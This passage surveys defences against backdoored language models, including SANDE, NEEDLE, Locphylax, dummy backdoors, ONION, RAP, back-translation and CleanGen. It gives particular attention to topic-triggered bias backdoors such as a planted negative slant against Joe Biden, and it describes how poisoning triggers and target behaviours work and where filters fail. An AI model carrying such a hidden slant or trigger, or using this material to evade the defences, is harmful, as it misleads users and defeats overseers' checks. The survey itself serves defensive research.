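SANDE, the main method in *Simulate and Eliminate*, builds a stand-in for the missing trigger. The defender puts a string of adjustable embeddings, called a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary prompts. They freeze the model's weights and adjust the parrot prompt p until the model produces the unwanted response r:

L_parrot = −Σ log Pr(r | p, x)

Then they freeze p and train the model to answer normally in spite of it, just as OSFT does with a real trigger.

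This works only if the defender knows the unwanted response r. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that r is easier to find than the trigger, because an attack that nobody could notice would be pointless. A variant of SANDE needs only part of r, and in their experiments they gave it just the first token. They assume that r comes at the start of the answer. In their tests on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, r was always "You are stupid".

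SANDE is much less suited to bias backdoors. Li, Chen and colleagues give negative comments about Joe Biden as an example of output that a defender would notice, but Yan and colleagues found that people had trouble identifying the slant in such comments. A biased answer also needn't begin with any particular word, so the defender may have no r to train the parrot prompt on.

### NEEDLE: removing a direction from the weights

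Kim, Lampos and Drayson's own method, NEEDLE, needs an identified trigger and edits the weights without further training. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages the hidden states in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. After a small adjustment, this gives a "backdoor direction" b, the direction in which the trigger pushes the hidden states. Editing a layer's output weights W so that they can no longer add anything along b should stop the trigger from working.

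Unfortunately, b overlaps with the directions that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing b alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, R, by comparing refusals with compliant answers to harmful prompts. It then makes the edit using only the part of b that lies outside them:

u = (I − R·Rᵀ) · b

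W_new = W − u · (bᵀ · W) / ‖u‖²

The new weights add nothing along b, and what they add along the refusal directions stays the same. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34, correcting at each layer for the drift from earlier edits.

Across six attacks, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. CROW, which doesn't need the trigger, left an average ASR of 5.00% in Gemma and 63.25% in Qwen. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that cause refusals, where it left an ASR of up to 15.50%. Kim and colleagues expected this because, for these backdoors, the direction they want to remove largely coincides with the ones they want to protect.

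All six attacks used a word or phrase as the trigger. With a topic trigger, the defender would have to compare questions about the topic with questions about other things, so b would contain both the slant and the topic. Removing b might then damage the model's knowledge of the politician as well as change its attitude.

### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, designed Locphylax for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two triggers of their own, such as the phrase "Make life better" and a nonsense word. Both triggers get the response "What can I say". The loss has two parts:

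L_total = L_inj + α · L_cluster

L_inj is the ordinary loss on the clean and triggered examples. L_cluster pulls together the final-layer hidden states that the two planted triggers produce. It penalises each state's squared distance from the average for its own trigger and from the average for the other. The factor α brings the two terms to roughly the same size at the start. In the second stage, recovery fine-tuning, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers are present.

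Planting new backdoors in the first stage is meant to change the model's response to the hidden trigger too, an effect Lin and colleagues call backdoor aggregation. In one example, a poisoned model judging the sentiment of a film review answers "Aha, negative" when the hidden trigger is present. After the first stage, the same input produces "What can I say?", and after the second it produces "Negative". Nothing in the loss refers to the hidden trigger, so the model must be generalising from the planted ones, perhaps by treating any out-of-place text as a cue for the defender's phrase.

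Some of the evidence for aggregation comes from two-dimensional plots of the hidden states. The states produced by the hidden and planted triggers follow different paths through the middle layers and end up close together in the last one. A better test disables attention heads one at a time to see which ones the backdoor needs. In a Qwen model, the most important heads for the hidden backdoor were in layer 18 before planting and in layer 4 afterwards, the same layer as those for the planted backdoors. In a model poisoned through human feedback, the most important heads for the hidden backdoor were in layers 5 and 11 before planting and in layers 4, 6 and 7 afterwards. If this is right, the defender creates the shared mechanism by planting the new backdoors, and the hidden one need not have used it before. However, the hidden trigger should produce the defender's phrase after planting, and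 it isn't clear which output the test counts as a successful attack.

Lin and colleagues report that Locphylax reduces the average ASR to 4.41%. This figure comes from the results in the table, where each entry is the ASR in percent, averaged over three triggers: a single word, a short phrase and a long passage of Shakespeare.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
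| Mistral-7B | 95.60 | 41.47 | 18.73 | 5.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.31 | 90.29 | 27.49 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33 | 89.58 | 9.42 | 4.42 |

(For Llama-3-8B without a defence, the paper prints an average of 94.98%, but its three individual results average 94.31%.)

The 4.41% figure is the mean of the last column here. Every result in the table concerns one task and one target behaviour, although the abstract describes the figure as an average across multiple benchmarks. The model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor adds "Aha" to the front of the answer. This is very different from a bias backdoor because it doesn't slant the model's judgement, even though the task involves sentiment.

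Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax on harder targets, including backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests or put news stories in the wrong category. After Locphylax, these backdoors succeeded between 0% and 8.25% of the time. Another backdoor made the model refuse a harmful request and then answer it anyway. Locphylax reduced its success rate to 0% in both models, and Fine-mixing also reached 0% in one of them, but this test used only 26 prompts.

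### The dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) plants a single backdoor and uses no clustering loss. The method assumes that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the hidden backdoor causes, and the planted backdoor is made to cause the same kind. If the hidden backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the defender plants a "dummy" that does the same when the prompt contains the made-up word "BadMagic". The defender then removes the dummy by training the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain that word.

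The case for this method rests on a measurement called the trigger-activated change (TAC). For a trigger t, it is the average difference that adding t makes to the hidden state at a given layer:

TAC(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Iwahana and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the changes for pairs of backdoors. In the middle and later layers, two backdoors of the same type, such as two odd words, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For different types, such as an odd word and a literary style, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

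The two triggers might look similar inside the model simply because they lead to similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues found four test prompts, out of 99, where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the internal similarity stayed high. They also found 16 prompts where an ordinary jailbreak, which alters the prompt but not the model, led to almost the same answer as the triggers did. On these prompts, the triggers' changes to the hidden states resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. Both results suggest that similar answers don't fully explain the similarity, but the samples are small, and Iwahana and colleagues don't treat the first check as a definitive causal test. The models in these checks had also learned both backdoors in the same training run, and an unknown backdoor might have less in common with one that the defender adds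 later.

Iwahana and colleagues tested the method on three models that already had a hidden backdoor: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. The method reduced attack success rates from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training Llama on refusals without planting anything left rates of 24–88%, so the dummy backdoor contributes to the removal. CROW left rates of 76–91%.

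The method also worked in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and it removed three hidden backdoors at once when the dummy was included in the original training data. In another test, the hidden trigger made the model get maths problems wrong. Removing a dummy with the same effect raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%. This backdoor had no fixed wording to unlearn, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is much easier to define than a slanted opinion.

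The dummy backdoor may have worked partly because its trigger resembled the hidden one. In the Llama model with the random-string trigger, "BadMagic" made the model comply with 33% of harmful requests even before it was planted, compared with 5% with no trigger. The hidden backdoor apparently responded a little to any odd string. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because "BadMagic" had little initial effect on the Llama models with the other two triggers, and the dummy removed those backdoors too.

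The method can fail when the defender guesses the hidden backdoor's behaviour wrongly. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model say "You are stupid" in models whose hidden backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the hidden backdoor's success rate from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but in Mistral the rate rose from 82.83% to 83.84%. They suggest planting several dummies with different behaviours and removing them together, but they haven't tested this.

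### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues studied transfer between different behaviours more systematically. Their eight backdoors form four pairs: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in upper or lower case. They removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the other seven.

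In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that change the case, also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The two backdoors that output a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average success rate stayed near 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that outputting a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours do.

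Most of these experiments don't test the defence itself, because the researchers planted the backdoors together instead of adding one later, as a defender would. The closest test uses Gaperon, a family of models whose makers built French and German backdoors into them during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the newer lower-case backdoor reduced the success rates of both older ones. At least in this case, then, a defender can weaken a backdoor from a much earlier stage of training by planting and then removing another.

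To explain which backdoors disappear together, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the question is whether removing backdoor A also removes backdoor B. They feed the model text containing B's trigger and measure how much the removal of A has changed the output of each attention head and feed-forward block. They do the same for a model from which they have removed B directly. The CASD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of measurements:

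CASD(A, B) = Σ |change from removing A − change from removing B|

B's remaining success rate tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models and about 0.9 in the others. B's success rate also seems to stay high as the distance shrinks, then drop sharply once the distance falls below a threshold. The threshold was around 300 for the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, but the scale differs between models, so this number means little for other models.

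This correlation is the closest available answer to how similar two backdoors must be for removing A to also remove B, but a defender can't use it, because calculating the distance requires B's trigger and a copy of the model without B. The correlation is also limited evidence about causes, because a small distance may be a result of successful transfer rather than the reason for it. If removing A stops B's trigger from working, the model will process text containing that trigger much as it would after B's direct removal, so the distance will be small.

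Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers' similar form could also explain the result. All eight are sequences of three uncommon words, so the model may just be learning to ignore such sequences. To check, they replaced the trigger of the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of pair, since other backdoors were more strongly linked to the French one to begin with. The check covered only one pair of backdoors, so it can't settle whether the triggers' form explains the result.

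### Do backdoors share machinery?

*Plato's Form* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that different backdoors have effects in common. In its preliminary study, many different attacks shifted the weights in correlated ways. Its defence, ProtoPurify, plants known backdoors in a separate base model instead of the suspect one. It records how each backdoor changes the weights, combines the changes into a prototype, and removes whatever matches the prototype from the suspect model. BD-VAX, a similar defence that compares clean and deliberately backdoored versions of a model, did less well when Kim and colleagues tested it, leaving average attack success rates of 37.58% in Gemma and 27.75% in Qwen.

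Studies disagree mainly about whether the planted backdoor has to cause the same behaviour as the hidden one. Iwahana and colleagues found that it did. But Lin and colleagues removed backdoors that caused harmful compliance by planting one that outputs "What can I say", and Bouger and colleagues removed a language backdoor by planting one that changes letter case. Results for fixed phrases also conflict. Lin and colleagues removed "Aha" by planting a different phrase, while Bouger and colleagues found fixed sentences very hard to remove this way.

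The differences in method may explain this. Lin and colleagues use two planted triggers and train the model to make their hidden states more similar, which could affect backdoors that a single planted trigger would miss. Bouger and colleagues also found that transfer grew stronger with a higher learning rate and with more triggered examples in the removal data, so transfer that failed in one study might have succeeded with those changes. Nobody has run the three methods on the same hidden backdoors. For now, it is safest to assume that transfer is likely when the behaviours match and the triggers look alike, and hard to predict otherwise.

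### No test on a bias backdoor

None of the work in the table below tested a fluent slant with a semantic trigger.

| Method | What the defender must know | Unwanted behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SANDE | The unwanted response, or its first token | A fixed insult |
| NEEDLE | The trigger | A fixed insult, a fixed refusal, a secret key in code |
| Locphylax | Nothing about the hidden backdoor | "Aha" before the answer, harmful compliance, wrong news category |
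| Dummy backdoor | The type of behaviour | Harmful compliance, a fixed insult, wrong answers in maths |
| Bouger and colleagues | Nothing about the hidden backdoor | Change of language, positive or negative text, a fixed sentence, change of case |

Iwahana and colleagues say one of their tests manipulates sentiment, but its target output is "You are stupid", as in the SANDE and NEEDLE experiments.

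The positive and negative backdoors of Bouger and colleagues come closest to a bias backdoor. The model writes fluent text with no fixed wording, and a classifier judges its sentiment. But three odd words trigger the backdoors whatever the subject, and the sentiment is neither aimed at anyone in particular nor subtle. The researchers kept only training examples that the classifier confidently labelled as positive or negative, and one printed example begins "It is an absolute disaster".

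A topic trigger would be a harder test for all three planting methods. The triggers they plant are mostly strings or phrases that look out of place in a prompt, and the removal stage may partly teach the model to ignore such things. A question about a politician contains nothing out of place. The defender could plant a topic trigger, for example by training the model to disparage one company and then training it to be fair again. Whether that would weaken a hidden slant against a politician depends on whether slants on different topics rely on the same mechanisms inside the model, which none of these experiments examined. If the defender already knew the topic, they wouldn't need to plant anything, because they could train the model directly on fair answers about it.

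## Can the trigger be filtered out of the prompt?

An input filter tries to keep the trigger from reaching the model by deleting or rewriting part of the prompt, or by rejecting the prompt. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't change the model's weights, so it suits people who use a model through a web service and can't retrain it. Most filters look for something that doesn't belong in the prompt, which is a problem when the trigger is the subject of the user's question.

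### Deleting odd words

The best-known filter comes from *ONION*, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020). It relies on the fact that a word inserted at random makes a sentence less natural. A separate language model, usually the small and old GPT-2, measures this as perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log Pr(token | the tokens before it))

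ONION calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt, p_0. It then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of what is left, p_i. The suspicion score of word i is

f_i = p_0 − p_i

and ONION deletes the word if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the prompt is "How does the cf new tax law work?" and its perplexity is 310. Three of its words might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

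| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 45 | 265 |
| new | 290 | 20 |
| tax | 330 | −20 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", so the suspect model receives an ordinary question. Lowering the threshold to 10 makes ONION delete "new" as well, and the user may get an answer about the wrong law.

Researchers first tested ONION on classifiers. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used BERT models that label reviews as positive or negative, and set the threshold so that ONION wrongly flagged about 1% of clean reviews. ONION missed only 3% to 8% of the reviews with a rare trigger word, but more than 99% of those with a trigger sentence, because a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. In toxic comments, it missed 27% to 56% of rare trigger words. Offensive comments contain unusual words of their own, and once ONION deletes those, the classifier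 may label the comment harmless, as the attacker wanted.

Results on larger models are similar. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, after ONION and depending on the model, the composite backdoor attack (CBA) still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time on news classification and 2% to 50% on question classification. Deleting any one part of CBA's trigger should stop it. An attack whose trigger is an emotional style, spread over the whole text, still succeeded at least 98% of the time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that ONION gave limited protection against a trigger that isn't a word. Deleting words more aggressively sometimes stopped the backdoor by accident, but would also risk damaging clean prompts.

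### Perturbing the prompt

Another kind of filter changes the prompt slightly and checks how much the output changes. Backdoor training teaches a model to respond to the trigger with the attacker's output, whatever else the prompt contains, so a triggered output should be unusually stable. Yang and colleagues put trigger words into strings of random words, and their backdoored classifiers still gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

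Their own method, RAP (robustness-aware perturbation), makes use of this stability. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word to add to the input. They adjust the word's embedding until adding it to clean inputs lowers the model's confidence in the protected label by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.1. When the model later gives an input x that label, the defender runs it again with the rare word t added and calculates

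δ = Pr(label | x) − Pr(label | x + t)

RAP flags an input as triggered if δ is below a threshold, meaning the model's confidence has hardly changed. It needs only two runs of the model per input, while ONION needs about 200 perplexity calculations for a 200-word text. In the tests on reviews, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered inputs, including when the trigger was a sentence.

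An older test, STRIP, makes several altered copies of the input and checks whether the model's predictions vary. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested it in *DUP* on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, which they had trained as classifiers. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, was between 51% and 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. It did no better on BERT in the same study, so the size of the newer models is probably not the reason. Yang and colleagues attribute STRIP's poor performance to its random word replacements, which can delete a short trigger and make the triggered input behave like a clean one.

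RAP and STRIP are hard to apply to a chatbot. An open-ended answer has no protected label, and two good answers to the same question can differ in most of their words. The defender would first need a way to measure the relevant change in an answer, which for a bias backdoor is a change in slant. RAP also needs access to the embedding layer, so someone who can only send prompts can't use it.

### Rewriting the prompt

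A defender can also rewrite the whole prompt to try to remove the trigger. The usual method is back-translation, which means translating the prompt into another language and back. This can remove a trigger word. Unlike ONION, it can also remove an unusual style or sentence structure.

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares ONION with back-translation through Chinese on Llama-2-7B models that classify short texts. The table gives the attack success rate for film reviews, in percent.

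| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.12 | 40.68 | 29.03 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.01 | 94.20 | 50.00 |
| Biblical style | 69.08 | 72.04 | 31.35 |
| Unusual grammar | 100.00 | 96.27 | 33.77 |

Back-translation did better against all four triggers, but attacks still succeeded about 30% to 50% of the time. On the other two tasks, the success rate ranged from 8% to 76%. CROW and the planting methods did much better in their own tests, although those tests used different models and attacks.

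### False alarms

When an input filter lowers accuracy, it mostly harms ordinary users, because nearly all prompts are clean. In the experiments of Mo and colleagues, ONION lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 6 to 9 percentage points for film reviews and by 20 to 29 points for sorting questions into six types, where the inputs are short and have few words to spare. When the task was recognising emotions in tweets, ONION even raised the success rate of the rare-word backdoor, from 30.59% to 42.76%. Mo and colleagues attribute this to ONION deleting harmless words and leaving the model with broken sentences. Back-translation lowered clean accuracy by less than 4 points on every task.

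A filter that rejects prompts can keep its false alarm rate near a chosen target. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a filter for models that write by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. The filter hides one token of the prompt at a time to find suspicious ones. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set its threshold, aiming for 5% false alarms. On new clean prompts given to models with no backdoor, the rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%.

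Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a public chatbot. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the filter caught every one, 100,000 prompts would produce 100 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The rate can also change as people use the model differently. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector based on how well a smaller model predicts the suspect model's output. Most of the detector's false alarms came from clean prompts with short answers. The paper warns that a threshold set for one kind of work may be wrong for another, and suggests sending suspicious prompts for further checks.

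### When the topic is the trigger

All of these filters have trouble with a semantic trigger. Yan and colleagues illustrate virtual prompt injection (VPI), the attack that ties a slant to a topic, with the prompt "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan", in which no word is out of place. If ONION deleted "Biden" because GPT-2 assigned the name a low probability, it might remove the trigger, but it would also remove what the user was asking about.

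Paraphrasing has a similar problem. According to *Probe before You Talk* (2025), it assumes that rewording destroys the trigger but preserves the meaning of a normal prompt. Rewording can't do both when the trigger is a topic, because the topic is part of the meaning. A faithful paraphrase of a question about Biden's health care plan is still about that plan, so it still contains the trigger.

A perturbation test might do slightly better, since it checks the model's behaviour instead of the prompt's wording. It would be suspicious if a model disparaged Biden however much the defender altered the rest of the prompt. But a model with an ordinary, unplanted bias would do the same, and so would a fair model asked about a politician with a terrible record. Rejecting flagged prompts would also mean refusing to discuss the topic with anyone.

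The same is true of filters that can recognise topics. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) gives a prompt for a language model to check users' requests for suspected triggers, including text with a similar meaning. The model could easily spot questions about Biden, but the defender would have to suspect that topic first, and filtering it out would block every legitimate user who asked about it. This might be acceptable for a company's customer-service bot, which has no need to discuss presidents, but not for a general assistant.

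Syntactic bias backdoors may be hard to filter too. ONION is unlikely to flag trigger words as common as "honestly", which Das and colleagues used. Back-translation looks more promising, because a paraphrase could drop such a word without changing the question's meaning. However, Das and colleagues didn't test a pure input filter.

So far, this argument is based only on how the filters work. None of the experiments above tested ONION, RAP, STRIP or back-translation on a topic trigger. Mo and colleagues ran ONION and back-translation only on classification tasks, although they tested a different defence on VPI.

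Some indirect evidence suggests that rewording the prompt wouldn't help. Yan and colleagues made sure their test questions didn't closely match the wording of any poisoned training question, but at a poisoning ratio of 1% the backdoored model still answered 44.5% of the Biden questions negatively. The slant therefore carried over to new wordings, like those a paraphrase would produce. It did not carry over to other people, since negative answers about Kamala Harris rose only from 0% to 1.5%. Replacing Biden's name with someone else's would probably avoid the trigger, but would also change the question.

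### Filtering the training data

Yan and colleagues tested a defence that filters the training data instead of the prompt. The poisoned answers follow a hidden instruction that the question doesn't contain, so they should fit the question less well than clean answers do. The researchers had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded those below a threshold. This cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200.

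The original dataset contained 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the total. The table shows how many were left, calculated from the published ratios. It also gives GPT-4's quality rating, out of 10, for answers from a model trained without the filter.

| Topic and slant | Answer quality | Poisoning ratio after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 4.4 | 0.03% | about 3 |
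| Joe Biden, negative | 5.3 | 0.15% | about 14 |
| OpenAI, positive | 6.0 | 0.13% | about 12 |
| Abortion, negative | 6.4 | 0.70% | about 64 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 6.6 | 1.14% | about 106 |
| Abortion, positive | 6.7 | 0.90% | about 83 |

Filtering reduced the slant to about the clean model's level in the first three cases, but helped less in the other three. With praise for Biden, the filter kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, so it was no better at finding the poison than deleting examples at random. The quality ratings suggest that the filter works when the slant makes an answer noticeably worse, and favourable answers about Biden were nearly as good as normal ones. A more subtle slant would presumably be even harder to filter out.

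They also tried diluting the poisoned data with fair answers about the same topic. With poisoned examples at 0.5% of the training data, 44.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. Adding an equal number of fair examples lowered this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many lowered it to 13.0%. As they point out, a developer can't cover every controversial topic this way.

Both defences need access to the training data, so neither helps someone who has downloaded the finished model.

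### Asking for an unbiased answer

The downloader can still add an instruction to the prompt. Yan and colleagues appended a sentence asking the model to respond accurately and avoid bias. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca 7B. In a backdoored GPT-3.5, it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the clean model gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time. More capable models may follow such an instruction better, though two models from 2023 are weak evidence for a trend.

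Mo and colleagues added examples to the prompt instead of filtering out the trigger. Before each question about Biden or OpenAI, they showed a poisoned Llama-2-7B up to five objective answers about a related topic, such as Donald Trump or DeepMind. At best, this lowered the share of negative answers from 48.63% to 35.48% for Biden and from 80.65% to 55.25% for OpenAI. The clean model's figures were 1.13% and 5.85%. They call the reduction satisfactory, but about 72% of the increase over the clean model remained for Biden and 66% for OpenAI. They also used a clean Llama-2-7B to write the examples, and a defender who has a clean model could put the user's question to that model instead.

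## What does a second, trusted model add?

A defender who has a clean model can compare the suspect model with it and correct the suspect where the two differ, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. This comparison checks the suspect model's output rather than the user's prompt, so it avoids the main weakness of input filters and needs no special treatment for topic triggers.

Defenders have used a clean second model in two main ways. CleanGen uses it to check the suspect model's answers token by token, while Fine-mixing and Lethe combine the weights of the two models. Both approaches require the defender to trust the second model, and it isn't obvious why someone who has a good model they trust would keep the suspect one.

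### How CleanGen works

To choose each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. *CleanGen* is based on the observation that a trigger raises the probability of the attacker's tokens far above what a model without that backdoor would give them. The defence checks for such gaps as the suspect model generates its answer:

1. The suspect model proposes the next k tokens.
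2. The reference model processes the same text and calculates the probability that it would have given to each proposed token.
3. CleanGen divides the suspect's probability by the reference's to get a suspicion score, s = P_suspect / P_reference.
4. CleanGen keeps each token whose score is below a threshold. At the first token that reaches the threshold, it discards that token and the proposed tokens after it, and the reference model supplies a replacement for that one position.
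5. The suspect model continues from the corrected text, and the steps repeat until the answer is complete.

The paper sets the threshold at 20 and k at 4. Suppose the suspect model gives its next word a probability of 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.02. The score is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 3 and the word stays. A per-token test like this detects sharp departures from the reference model better than mild ones.

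Replacing one word can change much more than that word, because the suspect model bases every later token on the corrected text. If the reference model replaces the first word of a hostile clause, the suspect model may never write the rest of it.

The value of k mainly affects speed. The reference model can score several tokens in one pass, which saves time. But if k is large, CleanGen discards more of the suspect model's tokens when it finds a suspicious one early in the batch.

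The two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise they would assign probabilities to different pieces of text, and CleanGen couldn't compare those probabilities. The researchers built their reference models by fine-tuning base models that had the right tokenizer on 1,800 ordinary conversations and 200 examples of harmless behaviour.

### The original tests

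*CleanGen* reports results for five backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. AutoPoison trains a model to mention a brand, and Chat Backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | Suspect model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, negative answers about Joe Biden | Alpaca 7B | 35 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| VPI, inserted code | Alpaca 7B | 45 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
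| AutoPoison | Alpaca-2-7B | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Alpaca-2-7B | 77 | 12 | 83 | 3 |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Vicuna-7B | 65 | 76 | 21 | 2 |

The first row is the most relevant because it covers a genuine bias backdoor. Fine-tuning on the same 2,000 examples used for the reference model removed only about a quarter of the negative answers. Pruning removed most of them but damaged the model, lowering its MT-Bench score from 5.08 to 3.20. With CleanGen, the score was 5.11.

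AutoPoison is weaker evidence. The test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the word "McDonald", so it measures whether the model mentions the brand, not whether the model praises the brand. In one example, the backdoored model defines a polygon correctly and then brings up the McDonald's logo. Plain fine-tuning also reduced this attack's success rate to zero.

The Biden result has limits too. GPT-3.5 rated each answer's sentiment towards Biden from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as a success for the attacker. The 2% figure counts the answers that still leaned against him, but doesn't measure how strongly they leaned or how far CleanGen moved the others. The test also covered only one politician and one direction of slant. The attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, and the backdoor worked about a third of the time. Das and colleagues later tried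 CleanGen on bias backdoors with much higher poisoning ratios.

Some of these slants were mild. In one printed example, the undefended model was asked for Biden's favourite books. It listed four well-known novels and added that people had criticised his choices because some of the books had controversial themes. With CleanGen, the model named two novels and explained what he admired about them. The two lists share only one title, so both were probably guesses. CleanGen removed the criticism of Biden, but it can't correct the answer if neither model can produce the right one.

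On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in every test, so the suspect model still wrote nearly all of each answer. It replaced more when the trigger was present, except with inserted code, where the attacker's line is a small part of the program. The exact threshold made little difference for these backdoors. The share of negative answers about Biden stayed between 1% and 4% at thresholds from 5 to 50.

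A second model doesn't help if the suspect model decides which tokens to keep. Another experiment used speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a second model draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. The clean model wrote the drafts and the suspect model checked them. In this setup, 38% of answers about Biden were negative, slightly more than with no defence.

### CleanGen and refusals

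CleanGen did much worse when Min and colleagues tested it on their own backdoors in Llama-2-7B. It stopped all five backdoors that insert an insult (0% attack success for each), but it often failed against backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. The table gives the refusal backdoors' success rates in percent.

| Refusal backdoor | No defence | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.50 | 11.00 | 19.63 |
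| Three triggers at once | 82.16 | 53.50 | 2.38 |
| Any one of three triggers | 89.90 | 55.50 | 0.54 |
| Sleeper | 54.91 | 45.50 | 0.56 |
| VPI with a fixed phrase | 98.99 | 67.00 | 0.50 |

The likely reason is that clean models often refuse requests too. A clean model would almost never insult a user in the middle of an explanation of motherboards, so an insult there gets a very high suspicion score. But the reference model may assign a fair probability to the opening words of a refusal, and once an answer has begun as a refusal, any model is likely to continue it as one.

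The refusal results show that CleanGen's success depends on how improbable the attacker's output is under the reference model. A slanted opinion, like a refusal, consists of words that a clean model might also use. CleanGen still worked well on the Biden backdoor, so the refusal results don't show that it fails on bias.

### Mixing the weights of two models

The other approach produces a single repaired model. *Lethe*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes Fine-mixing, which mixes the suspect model's weights with the clean pretrained weights from before fine-tuning. The defender then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. Mixing weakens the backdoor but presumably also weakens the useful things the model learned during fine-tuning, which the final fine-tuning can restore.

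In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Fine-mixing did much better than plain fine-tuning but not as well as Locphylax.

Fine-mixing requires the defender to have clean original weights. This is realistic when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a well-known public one. Fine-mixing does not help if the backdoor dates from pretraining, because both sets of weights would then carry it. Chen and colleagues also mention a method by Arora and colleagues that merges several models with the same architecture and task, but they object that a defender may not have several such models.

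### Lethe

Lethe is for someone who has a pretrained model and a training dataset but not enough computing power to fine-tune the model. They pay a provider to do it, and the provider may return a model with a backdoor. The user still has the original model and data, and can afford to train on a small part of the data. The defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on about 10% of the clean data, using the cheap LoRA method. The result is a clean model of the same size as the suspect but with much less training.
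2. Merge the weights of the clean model and the suspect.
3. Before each prompt reaches the merged model, pick out its keywords, look up their definitions in WordNet, a dictionary database, and add the definitions to the prompt.

The merge uses a formula called spherical linear interpolation:

W_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · W_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · W_clean

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the share of each model, from 0 for the suspect alone to 1 for the clean model alone. When the angle is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as an ordinary weighted average, (1 − t) · W_suspect + t · W_clean. In a comparison on Llama-2, both versions got the same combined score for security and accuracy. Chen and colleagues chose the spherical version because they found the ordinary average less stable across models.

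Merging should weaken the backdoor more than the task because both models have learned the task but only one has learned the backdoor. This isn't guaranteed, since a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Halving the weight change that planted a backdoor might remove the behaviour completely or hardly affect it.

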